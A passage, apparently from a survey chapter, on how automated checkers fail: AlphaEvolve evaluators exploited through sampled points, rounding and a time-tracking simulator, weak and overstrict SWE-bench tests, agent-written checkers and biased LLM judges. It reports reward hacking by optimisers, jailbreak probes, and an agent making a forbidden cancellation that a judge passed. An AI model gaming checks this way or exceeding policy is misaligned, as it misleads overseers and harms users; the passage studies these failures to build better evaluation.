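Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, illustrates the cycle with a packing problem. The aim is to place a number of equal circles in a square with sides of length 1 and make them as large as possible. Each program proposes a list of centres, and the evaluator computes the largest radius that fits:

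radius = the smaller of (distance from any centre to the nearest side) and (half the distance between the two closest centres)

With two circles centred at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), each centre is 0.25 from the nearest side and half the distance between the centres is about 0.35, so the score is the smaller value, 0.25. A mutation that moves the centres to (0.29, 0.29) and (0.71, 0.71) scores 0.29, and AlphaEvolve keeps it.

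For harder problems, Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for a good construction rather than output one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to a fast search through millions of candidates. The team tried 67 problems, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36.

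The circle-packing evaluator is hard to fool, except through rounding errors, because it measures every distance that matters. Many of the other problems require a function that meets some condition at infinitely many points, which a program can't test one by one.

### A condition tested at only some points

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve raised its score by exploiting flaws in the evaluator. For example, one evaluator was supposed to check that a quantity was positive everywhere but tested it only at separate points.

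A small example, not taken from their paper, shows what can go wrong. Let

f(θ) = 1 + a cos θ + b cos 2θ

and suppose the task is to make a as large as possible without f ever going below zero. The best possible value is √2, or about 1.4142. No larger value works, because at 135° the last term is zero and f equals 1 − a/√2, which is negative if a is more than √2. The value √2 itself works with b = 1/2, because f is then equal to (cos θ + 1/√2)², and a square is never negative.

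Now suppose the evaluator tests only 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. It accepts a = 2 and b = 1, because f is 4 at the first angle and 0 at the other three. At 120°, which it never tests, f is −0.5. Testing more angles reduces the error without removing it:

| Spacing of tested angles | Largest a the evaluator accepts | Lowest value f really takes |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 2.0000 | −0.5000 |
| 60° | 1.5000 | −0.0625 |
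| 10° | 1.4196 | −0.0038 |
| Every angle | 1.4142 | 0 |

With the 10° spacing, the false record beats the true optimum by only 0.4%. It is harder to spot than the false record of 2 because genuine improvements on such problems are often just as small.

Every valid answer to this problem scores at most 1.4142, so any candidate with a higher score is invalid. The highest-scoring bin therefore contains no valid answers, and a system that submits its top-scored candidate will eventually always submit an invalid one. AlphaEvolve also builds new programs from high-scoring ones, so a small violation tends to grow once it appears.

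Mathematicians have found many other loopholes. A blog post about the same project, *math discovery at scale*, mentions degenerate solutions and evaluators that accepted approximate solutions too easily. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, and found that such exploits were frequent. One user said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often "cheating." One program created a new type of list and redefined its length.

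The interface in that study included a language model that looked for known loopholes before a run started. It caught many common ones, but new ones still appeared during the runs, so the mathematicians started short runs, inspected the results and revised the evaluator before committing to a run of several days.

### Noisy scores and missing results

An evaluator can also mislead a search without containing an obvious mistake. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to detect misuse, in this case requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve generated about 2,500 designs and scored them by their errors on validation data.

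The search produced better probes, closing about half of the gap in test error between the attention probe, a standard design, and the best performance the team thought possible. However, results on measures held out of the score lagged behind the score itself. For example, the score left out jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. On a set of existing jailbreaks, the final AlphaEvolve probe missed 11.28% of attacks, while the attention probe missed 2.40%. The team gives no error bars for these figures, but they show that a design can improve overall and still get worse at something the score omits.

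Part of the apparent progress came from noise. Training the same probe design from different random starting points gives different results, and Kramár and colleagues think that a large early improvement in the score was mostly luck. If all 2,500 designs were equally good and each score had independent, normally distributed noise, the best score would still be about 3.5 standard deviations too high. Averaging nine training runs per design would cut that overestimate to a third, and the team averaged several runs to reduce the noise.

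The team also used AlphaEvolve to improve a prompt that generates jailbreaks, so that they could test the probes against new attacks. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The evaluator counted the missing responses as successful attacks, which raised the score. The team fixed this by counting a missing response as a failed attack.

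### A simulator with a hidden clock

Simulators can expose information that a candidate shouldn't have. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) documents a case from geometry. A singularity is a point where a shape defined by equations isn't smooth, such as a point where a curve crosses itself. Mathematicians try to remove singularities with a sequence of operations called blow-ups. To prove that the sequence ends, they look for a ranking function, which assigns each stage a value that keeps falling but can't fall forever. Nobody has found a general ranking function for number systems of positive characteristic.

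Bérczi built a simulator of a simplified blow-up process and used AlphaEvolve to evolve ranking functions for it. In the first few runs, some functions used signals that changed with time, such as the number of exceptional divisors, which are by-products of earlier blow-ups. Such a count tracks how many steps have passed. For example, a function that starts at 1,000 and subtracts 1 after each blow-up will fall at every step of a short simulation, whatever happens to the singularity. It would get a perfect score but provide no evidence about whether the process ends.

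Bérczi closed the loophole by giving each function only a fixed list of measurements of the current state, with no access to the history of the run. The simulator also checked that identical inputs always produced identical outputs.

The evaluator still tested only 71 singularities. AlphaEvolve found a function with no violations on any of them, and the function's structure suggested a general conjecture. Bérczi then found a counterexample. A new function passed an enlarged set of 100 cases, which included the counterexamples, and led to revised conjectures that still need proofs.

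### Patches that pass their tests

Coding agents most often use test suites as checkers. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real Python projects and grades each patch with tests the developers wrote to check one particular fix, so the tests can miss mistakes in other fixes.

*SWE-ABS* describes a task from the web framework Django in which a program has to supply a database password as text. The original test uses only a password that is already text, so twenty-five patches passed even though they didn't convert other values, such as whole numbers. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django task, where the tests check the function named in the problem report but not a second function that depends on it. A patch that fixes only the first function passes.

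Several studies have estimated how common such patches are. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose existing tests were too weak, and 92 (15.7%) of the 584 patches that had passed turned out to be wrong. *SWE-ABS*, the audit mentioned earlier, covered 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents, and its stronger tests rejected about one passing patch in five.

Formal verification gives a similar estimate for a newer model. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote a formal specification for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and looked for inputs on which a patch violated it. They found such inputs for about a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that had passed every hidden test. If the specifications are right, the tests' precision was about 75%.

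Those specifications could be wrong, just as a formal theorem can misstate the original. A language model wrote them, and other models tried to refute them with counterexamples. The verification tools also can't read most ordinary Python, so they check a translated version of each patch.

Giving the agent a correct specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%. Asking it to write its own brought no improvement, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour, which is also the most common weakness of test suites.

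A patch can do what the issue asks and still not be what the project wants. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of those, so their decisions were noisy. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

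Maintainers rejected some passing patches because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. The figure of half is therefore neither the tests' false acceptance rate nor the share of passing patches that are wrong. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. Even so, a team that wants patches it can merge needs to check more than whether the tests pass.

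### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also require details that the task never mentions. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) reports a task in which a program had to accept descriptions stored in one text format. The tests also required the program to convert descriptions from another format, as the developers' own fix did. Three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 met the stated requirement but failed the tests. All three passed after the benchmark's creators removed the extra requirement.

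More attempts don't help much with such a test. An agent might eventually guess the hidden detail and pass, but that wouldn't make its solution better than the ones the test rejected.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports this problem throughout SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 as broken. Software engineers, working five to a task, put the number at 249. Some tests were too strict and some checked too little. Other tasks had instructions that left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

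Leading models pass 80.3% of these tasks, but the engineers judged only 65.9% to be sound, so at least 14 percentage points of the score must come from tasks they considered broken. Some of those passes could be due to weak tests, and others to lucky guesses or memorized fixes. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro.

It is hard to prove that a test is too strict just by loosening it, because a weaker test passes more patches whether or not the original was fair. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) therefore compares tasks whose tests are suspected of being too strict with control cases. It loosens one requirement and regrades existing patches without running the agents again. The loosened tests must still fail on the unrepaired code and pass every patch that passed before. One early sign that the suspicions are right is that 90% of failing patches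 on the suspected tasks failed only the tests for the requested change and broke nothing else, compared with 51% on tasks that raised no concern.

### Checkers written by agents

Agents now write many of their own checkers, both to test their work and to select training data. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how good these checkers are. It gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks and asked them to write a program for each task that would accept any correct solution and reject any wrong one. The tasks involved calling software tools, changing the state of an environment such as a simulated bank, or repairing code.

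The team then ran each checker on 4,993 hidden cases. Of these, 1,566 were right solutions, including some that did a task in an unusual but permitted way. The other 3,427 were wrong, including ordinary mistakes and 798 deliberate attempts to trick the checker. The table compares five of the models with a program that rejects everything.

| Model that wrote the checkers | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Attacks accepted |
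|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% |
| None (always rejects) | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Across all 19 models, the checkers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of correct solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of wrong ones. On average, they accepted 79.2% of correct solutions for tool calls, 40.2% for code repairs and 27.7% for tasks that changed an environment.

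In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, checkers that rejected every solution to their task caused between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections. These checkers also make the rejection rates look better than they should, because they never accept a wrong solution.

Average acceptance rates therefore make retries look more effective than they are. If GPT-6 Astra's checkers had a 67.4% chance of accepting each correct solution on every task, at least one of five different correct solutions would pass 99.6% of the time. But in a separate set of runs with the same model, between 68 and 75 of the 222 checkers were all-reject. Every attempt at those tasks fails, so the overall success rate could not exceed about 69%, even with a generator that was always correct.

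Yin and colleagues read 16 faulty checkers from GPT-6 Astra and found that each one enforced a rule that the task didn't contain. In a banking task, the checker's list of permitted tools left out a harmless query for looking up past disputes. All nine correct solutions used that query, so the checker rejected them all. In a shopping task, the checker had to recognise three office items from a list of keywords. The list didn't include headphones, so the checker counted only two items.

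The agents had tested their checkers, but the tests couldn't reveal these mistakes. In eight of the 16 cases, the agent tried only solutions that its mistaken rule allowed. For example, one checker rejected legitimate changes to certain Django files, but the agent's test solution changed a different file. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Testing wrong solutions wouldn't have helped either, because a checker can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason.

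In the other eight cases, no correct solution passed during testing, but the agent submitted the checker anyway. Some agents had used up their 20 allowed test executions. Setting GPT-6 Astra to reason for longer hardly changed the overall scores, but it made agents run out of test executions more often. With one agent framework, the number of runs that used all 20 rose from 4 to 77 out of 127.

The existing benchmarks that supplied the tasks also had faulty checkers, some of which counted a missing result as a success, as the jailbreak evaluator did. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 after an audit. In 35 of these, all from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another, the checker treated a browser that failed to start as evidence that a web page was safe. The checkers for three SWE-bench tasks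 gave full marks to an empty test report, so a submission that changed nothing could pass.

### Making these checkers stronger

One way to test a checker is to give it answers that are known to be wrong. Mutation testing does this by putting small, deliberate faults into a correct program and checking whether any tests fail. In *SWE-ABS*, a language model writes plausible but faulty patches that pass the existing tests. Three models vote on whether each patch is wrong, and another step writes tests that reject the faulty ones. The process also looks for correct patches that fail and loosens the tests responsible. *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for 50.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, while *UTBoost*, which generated extra tests without using deliberate faults, had strengthened 2%.

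Yin and colleagues applied the same idea to the checkers themselves. They removed or weakened one check at a time and required at least one test case to expose the change. They also confirmed that their test cases would catch a checker that accepted everything, one that rejected everything, and one that accepted only the reference solution. Catching the third kind matters for agent-written checkers, because a checker can pass a test with one familiar solution and still reject every other solution.

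Held-out tests show whether a rising score reflects real progress. Kramár and colleagues recommend doing a short run first and comparing the score with measures that AlphaEvolve isn't optimising. If the held-out measures lag, the team looks for the reason and fixes the evaluator before starting a larger run. Held-out tests lose this value if the team also uses them to choose which candidates survive, for example by trying twenty versions and keeping the one with the best held-out result, because the tests then become part of the score.

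Exact arithmetic can remove rounding errors from numerical results. Computers usually store decimals approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, and an evaluator that requires a sum greater than 0.3 would wrongly accept it. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve used fast, approximate arithmetic to search for a better bound on how quickly the work of multiplying large matrices must grow. A separate program then converted the final solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything. Logarithms can't usually be written as fractions, so the program replaced each one with a nearby fraction, rounded in the direction that could only make the bound more conservative.

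Exact arithmetic doesn't help with points that the evaluator never tests. In the example with f(θ), the values at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° were already exact. Writing f as a square settled the question because it covers every angle. *AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023), an earlier project that evolved fast approximations to functions such as 2ˣ, also needed separate proofs. Its search scored each program at a limited number of points, so the researchers bounded the error between those points using interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges of numbers.

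Other loopholes take an expert who understands the problem to catch. Bérczi's work on graph reconstruction, in the paper with the circle-packing example, went through several evaluators. The task is to rebuild a network of points and lines from the smaller networks left after deleting each point in turn. An early evaluator compared short summaries of the networks, but different networks can have the same summary. For example, a ring of six points and two separate triangles can have the same summary because every point in both has exactly two neighbours. A program could have learned to match summaries instead of rebuilding the right network.

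Bérczi replaced the summaries with exact comparisons. The new evaluator also shuffled the labels on the points, scored each program by its worst result across five shufflings, and kept any failed cases for later rounds. AlphaEvolve then found a method that rebuilt all 896 test networks of one type. Bérczi says this kind of redesign took more time than anything else in the project on ranking functions.

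## Language models as checkers where a right answer exists

An LLM judge reads a candidate and predicts whether it is right, whereas proof assistants, test suites and simulators check it by running a program. Developers use judges when they have no program to check the candidate, for example because it is a written argument or the transcript of a customer-service conversation. As long as a right answer exists, researchers can measure a judge's true and false acceptance rates by comparing its verdicts with that answer, as they do for tests.

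### How a judge reaches a verdict

A judge is usually a general-purpose language model prompted with the task, the candidate and instructions for assessing it. Zhou and colleagues told their judges to be impartial, look for mistakes and ignore the answer's length and formatting. The judges were given no reference answer, and each wrote out its reasoning before ending with "correct" or "incorrect". Other judges give a score or choose the better of two candidates.

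A model's verdict doesn't always follow from its reasoning. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, asked GPT-4 to check arithmetic expressions that all equalled 24, the required value. The model calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%, so it rejected some expressions after calculating the correct value.

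A judge may also answer a different question from the one in its prompt. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked two judges whether responses contained any word from a banned list. An audit of 18 cases where they disagreed found that the judge from OpenAI was wrong in 16. It had either quoted a banned word that wasn't in the response or flagged a word that wasn't on the list. Both mistakes came from matching meanings instead of letters, so a program that searched for the listed words would have avoided them.

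Judges often check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results, as Zhou and colleagues saw when they read individual verdicts. This works if the judge can solve the problem. On harder problems, the judge's own solution is more often wrong, so the judge rejects more right answers.

### Why convincing text is hard to check

An agent's transcript can look much the same whether its work was careful or careless. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line. The agent had to rewrite a slow database query to run faster but return the same results. In one attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In another, it created a new database and never compared the queries on the real one. Both attempts produced a faster query,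 but only the first was correct. The language model judging the attempts noticed the missing comparison but described the difference between them as slight. Running the original and rewritten queries on the real database would have shown whether their results matched.

Wrong answers from strong models are particularly convincing to judge models, and Zhou and colleagues found this in other subjects as well as mathematics. Their full experiment used 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each served as both generator and judge. For each problem, every judge assessed eight answers from each generator, half of them right where possible. In all three subjects, nearly every judge caught fewer mistakes as the generator got stronger. Two models that reason at length before answering were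 also tested as judges, and their performance fell in the same way, though less steeply.

This limits how much a judge can add to a strong generator. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o as the judge reduced the gap between the generators Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. The smaller model gained more because most of its mistakes were easy to catch. For Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest generators in the study, filtering added at most about 10 points at any level of difficulty.

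A more capable judge helps on some problems but not all. Zhou and colleagues measured judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing scores 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, which the generators solved 10 to 30% of the time, it levelled off at around 65%. On hard problems about reasoning from text, some judges did worse than guessing.

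In Iyengar's data, a judge picked at random from eight accepted 93.1% of right MATH-500 answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. An acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.8, compared with 18 in the earlier worked example. If these acceptance rates held on a task where one candidate in five is right, the precision ceiling would be about 31%.

### Position, length and self-preference

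A judge can make errors unrelated to an answer's content. Position bias, for example, makes it favour whichever candidate comes first, or whichever comes second. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, and swapped the order of the two candidates. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its choice in 32.0% of cases, and MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model, did so in 14.7%. At least one of the two verdicts must be wrong whenever the choice changes, so MiniMax-M2.7's accuracy, averaged over both orders, can't exceed about 93%. Running each comparison in both orders exposes these cases, but doesn't show which verdict was right.

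To measure length bias, Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers. The bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 21 judges, covering about 541,000 judgments, that found much less bias, under 0.011 for every judge. The two studies used different judges and probably measured the bias differently, so a developer couldn't use either result to correct for length bias in a new judge.

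Length can also distort the tests that researchers use to evaluate judges. RewardBench, a popular benchmark, tried to remove length as a clue by limiting how long the preferred answers could be. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer was then the right choice in 59.7% of pairs. A judge could therefore score above chance by always picking the shorter answer, regardless of content.

Language models may also favour their own outputs. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models recognise text they have written and prefer it. On tasks with a right answer, this preference is a bias only to the extent that the correctness of the model's answers doesn't justify it. A fair test therefore has to compare a model's verdicts on its own wrong answers with its verdicts on equally convincing wrong answers from other models. Models can also be too strict with their own answers. In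 one of the experiments by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected so many of its own right answers that checking them made the system perform far worse.

Removing all these biases would still not make a judge accurate. Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence for them. When the researchers changed only the style of the claims, the judges kept their verdicts 94.5% of the time. Other edits changed the meaning enough that human annotators agreed the verdict should change, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins or by removing the word "may". At a matched level of stability, the judges changed their verdicts after these edits only 31.9% of the time. They missed edits that made a claim sound more certain more often than edits that made it cover more cases.

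### GPT-4 checking its own plans and colourings

Stechly and colleagues compared self-checking with an external checker on problems where a short program can verify any answer. In Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver colours each point in a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, the solver finds a sequence of moves that rearranges a stack of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names for the moves and conditions.

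GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a second prompt asked the same model to check it. If the model found fault, the next prompt included its criticism and all the earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In the other versions, a program checked the answer. If it was wrong, the program either told the model so or asked the original question again. The table gives the share of 100 problems solved in each setting.

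| Problem | One answer, no check | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks, model told it was wrong | Program checks, same question repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

The last column shows results without criticism, so most of the improvement came from extra attempts and a reliable checker. Blocksworld was a partial exception because self-checking improved the result there, and success rose to 87% when the program also pointed out the first error in each plan.

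In a separate test on 500 proposed colourings, GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 right ones and accepted 25 of the 382 wrong ones. Its overall accuracy was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting everything. It accepted a slightly larger share of the wrong colourings than of the right ones, so its acceptance was, if anything, weak evidence that a colouring was wrong. Its written criticisms often referred to connections that weren't in the network.

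GPT-4's verdicts on Blocksworld plans depended heavily on familiar wording. It rejected 15% of correct plans when the moves had their usual names and 97% when they had misleading ones. The program that checked the plans gave the right verdict in both versions because it only has to follow the rules for each move.

These results come from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models are far better at such puzzles. The experiment remains useful because it kept the generator the same and changed only the checker. On graph colouring, the score was 2% with one checker and 40% with another.

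### Consistent verdicts on forbidden actions

Newer evidence comes from agents that change records on a customer's behalf. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can update an airline's or a shop's database, under a written policy on which changes it may make. In one episode, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the episode.

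Im ran 2,160 such episodes, using two OpenAI models as agents on 90 tasks, and compared several ways of checking them. Database-state scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the agent's required actions with the expected ones. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the conversation and the record of the agent's tool calls. A third checker, a simple rule, failed an episode if the agent changed the database when the task required no change, or left it unchanged when the task required a change.

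When the judge assessed the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with database-state scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. When the two disagreed, the judge was almost always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that database-state scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the episodes that database-state scoring passed.

Those counts mean that the judge passed about 96% of all episodes, which explains much of its consistency. A checker that passed every episode without reading it would agree with itself 100% of the time and with database-state scoring 53.4% of the time. The judge's agreement with database-state scoring was less than three points higher. A judge with high self-agreement makes mostly the same errors on each call, so asking it again will rarely correct them. Self-agreement doesn't measure how many errors the judge makes.

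Database-state scoring has its own errors, so Im and a colleague also read 120 of the episodes without seeing any checker's verdict. They confirmed 11 forbidden writes, where the agent changed the database when it shouldn't have. In the main experiment, the judge passed all 11. The judge's input had been shortened to fit a length limit, so Im repeated the test with full transcripts and two stronger judges. The table's first results column shows how often each checker agreed with the two readers on whether the agent handled the request correctly, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

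| Checker | Agreement with readers | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 56.8% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
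| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Database-state scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

Lack of information doesn't explain the weaker judges' failures, because the tool calls were in the transcript and adding the policy made no real difference. GPT-5.6 Sol did better without the policy. With it, the model caught every forbidden write but also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything right. A test using only forbidden writes would have missed those errors.

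The simple rule caught all 11 forbidden writes without calling a model, but it had an advantage over the judges. It used the benchmark's answer to whether each task required a change, while the judges had to work that out. For a cancellation, deciding whether the policy permits a change is most of the task. A company could easily use the rule for requests that always or never require a change, but for the rest someone would first have to decide each case. The rule also doesn't check what the change was. The readers found 53 episodes in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database, and the rule missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the agent was right to make a change but got the content or the timing wrong.

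Im also tested a language model as a gate that checked each database change before the agent made it. The gates didn't significantly reduce forbidden writes, and they blocked some legitimate ones. In two retail episodes, Im traced the blocks to the digest of the conversation that the gate received, which cut each message to 800 characters. In one case the order's status appeared at character 950, so the gate kept rejecting the change because the status was unconfirmed. In the other, the digest left out the messages where the customer had proved their identity. Mistakes in the software that prepares a model's evidence can therefore look like poor judgment by the model.

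The 11 forbidden writes are a small sample, all the judges came from one company, and Im was one of the two readers. An independent study that Im cites supports the main result. It covered 9,876 agent runs on the same benchmark, and judges had at most a 65% chance of ranking a successful run above a failed one. Im also cites evidence that database-state scoring is itself too lenient, because 8 to 17% of the changes agents made in the airline tasks broke the policy even though the database ended up as expected.

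### Filtering a single patch

Most of these judges accepted too many wrong answers. But rejecting right answers does the most damage when the system has only one candidate. Iyengar examined this on 492 SWE-bench Verified issues, using patches from a 32-billion-parameter coding agent. The judge was a language model that estimated the probability that each patch was right. Submitting one patch without a judge resolved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting it only if the judge gave it a probability of at least 0.5 resolved 25.1%.

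With one candidate, the success rate is p without a judge and tp with one, so a judge can only lower it. Dividing 25.1 by 32.5 gives t = 0.77, so the judge discarded almost a quarter of the right patches. It also discarded wrong patches, which may justify the loss if a wrong patch does more harm than no patch. Measured by success rate alone, Iyengar's planner did best when it ignored the judge for a single patch, used a lenient passing score for two, and used a stricter one for four or more, when other patches could replace a rejected one.

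The scores also depended partly on the issue, not just the patch. Issues that the agent solved more often received higher average scores, with a correlation of 0.59. This makes a judge look more useful than it is, because giving easier issues higher scores doesn't help a system choose among patches for the same issue. A right patch had a 79% chance of outscoring a wrong one across all issues, but a 75% chance when both patches were for the same issue.

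### Checks that judges do well

Judges do much better when the question is narrow and they are given the evidence. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) used a judge to screen test cases for a benchmark of agent memory. The judge scored 92 to 100% on seven kinds of case that a mechanical rule could settle, such as whether one phone number was the beginning of another. It scored roughly 65 to 75% on three kinds that required interpretation, such as recognising the same identifier in two languages. It also made occasional mistakes on the mechanical cases, such as confusing an intermediate state with the final one.

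*D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the higher agreement rates between a judge and a person. The paper presents 565 data-analysis tasks taken from scientific software projects. Before including a task, the team ran its reference program and asked GPT-5.2 to check the output files. One of the researchers independently checked 52 sets of outputs and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 48 of them (92.3%). In the other four cases, GPT-5.2 had rejected outputs that the researcher accepted.

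The judge had to confirm that every requested file existed, that none was empty or contained error messages, and that the values were plausible, which is easier than deciding whether an analysis was right. It also saw the files themselves, so it didn't have to rely on an agent's account of them. The result is encouraging for this kind of screening, but the sample is small. The published rates imply that the researcher rejected 21 of the 52 outputs. A judge that accepts, on average, 13% of the outputs a researcher would reject would still have about a 5% chance of accepting none of the 21.

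D3-Gym's other headline figure, 87.5%, is how often evaluation programs written by a language model agreed with programs written by doctoral students when Moussa and colleagues compared them on 424 solutions. The figure is easy to misread because only about 14% of the solutions were right by the students' standard, so programs that rejected everything would have scored 86%. Programs generated by a simpler method rejected almost everything and scored 86.1%. The team's own method was much more useful than the 1.4-point difference suggests, because its programs accepted 66.1% of the right solutions and rejected 91.0% of the wrong ones. Even so, those rates imply that only about 54% of the solutions they accepted were right.

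Comparing several attempts at the same task is another setting in which judges have helped. Kwok and colleagues showed a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two attempts at a time and asked for a score for each. An ordinary judge reports only its most probable score, which produced ties in 27% of single comparisons on Terminal-Bench V2. The new method uses the probabilities that the model assigned to all the possible scores:

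expected score = Σ (probability of each score × its value)

Suppose a judge gives one attempt a 60% chance of scoring 5 and a 40% chance of scoring 4, and gives another a 55% chance of 5 and a 45% chance of 4. An ordinary judge would output the most likely score, 5, for both. Their expected scores are 4.60 and 4.55, so using those ranks the first attempt higher. The full method uses a 20-level scale, prompts the judge separately about the task's requirements, the final output and any signs of errors, and averages the scores from several calls.

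In the database-query example, an ordinary judge using a five-point scale preferred the correct attempt in 12 of 100 trials and tied in the other 88. Breaking the ties at random would have given about 56 correct choices. Using expected scores gave 69 correct choices on the same scale and 77 on the 20-level scale. In the remaining 23 trials, the wrong attempt won, whereas the ordinary judge would have reported a tie in most of them. Over a larger set of attempts on Terminal-Bench V2, the judge ranked the successful attempt higher about 78% of the time.

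The language model judge improved the results of strong agents. On Terminal-Bench V2, it chose among five attempts per task from GPT-5.5, and its choices succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 83.1% for a single attempt and 92.1% for a perfect chooser. On SWE-bench Verified, it chose among one patch from each of three models and reached 78.2%, compared with 76.1% for the average of the three models and 84.4% for a perfect chooser. The best of the three models scored 76.8% alone, so the judge resolved about seven more of the 500 issues than that model did.

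The judge was generally a weaker model than the agents it assessed, so a judge doesn't have to match the generator to be useful. It had several advantages over the judges in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The transcripts included error messages and the output of commands the agents had run, so some of the evidence came from executing code. The judge could also compare two attempts at the same task instead of deciding whether a single answer was right. But a comparison always produces a winner, even if both attempts are wrong, and all five attempts had failed on 7.9% of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

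## Repeated checks, panels of judges and repair loops

A single verdict from an LLM judge is often wrong, so many systems call one judge several times, or call several judges, and take the majority verdict. Others have a language model repair each rejected answer, then check the repaired version. But judges share many of their mistakes, and a repair can damage a correct answer.

### The jury theorem and shared errors

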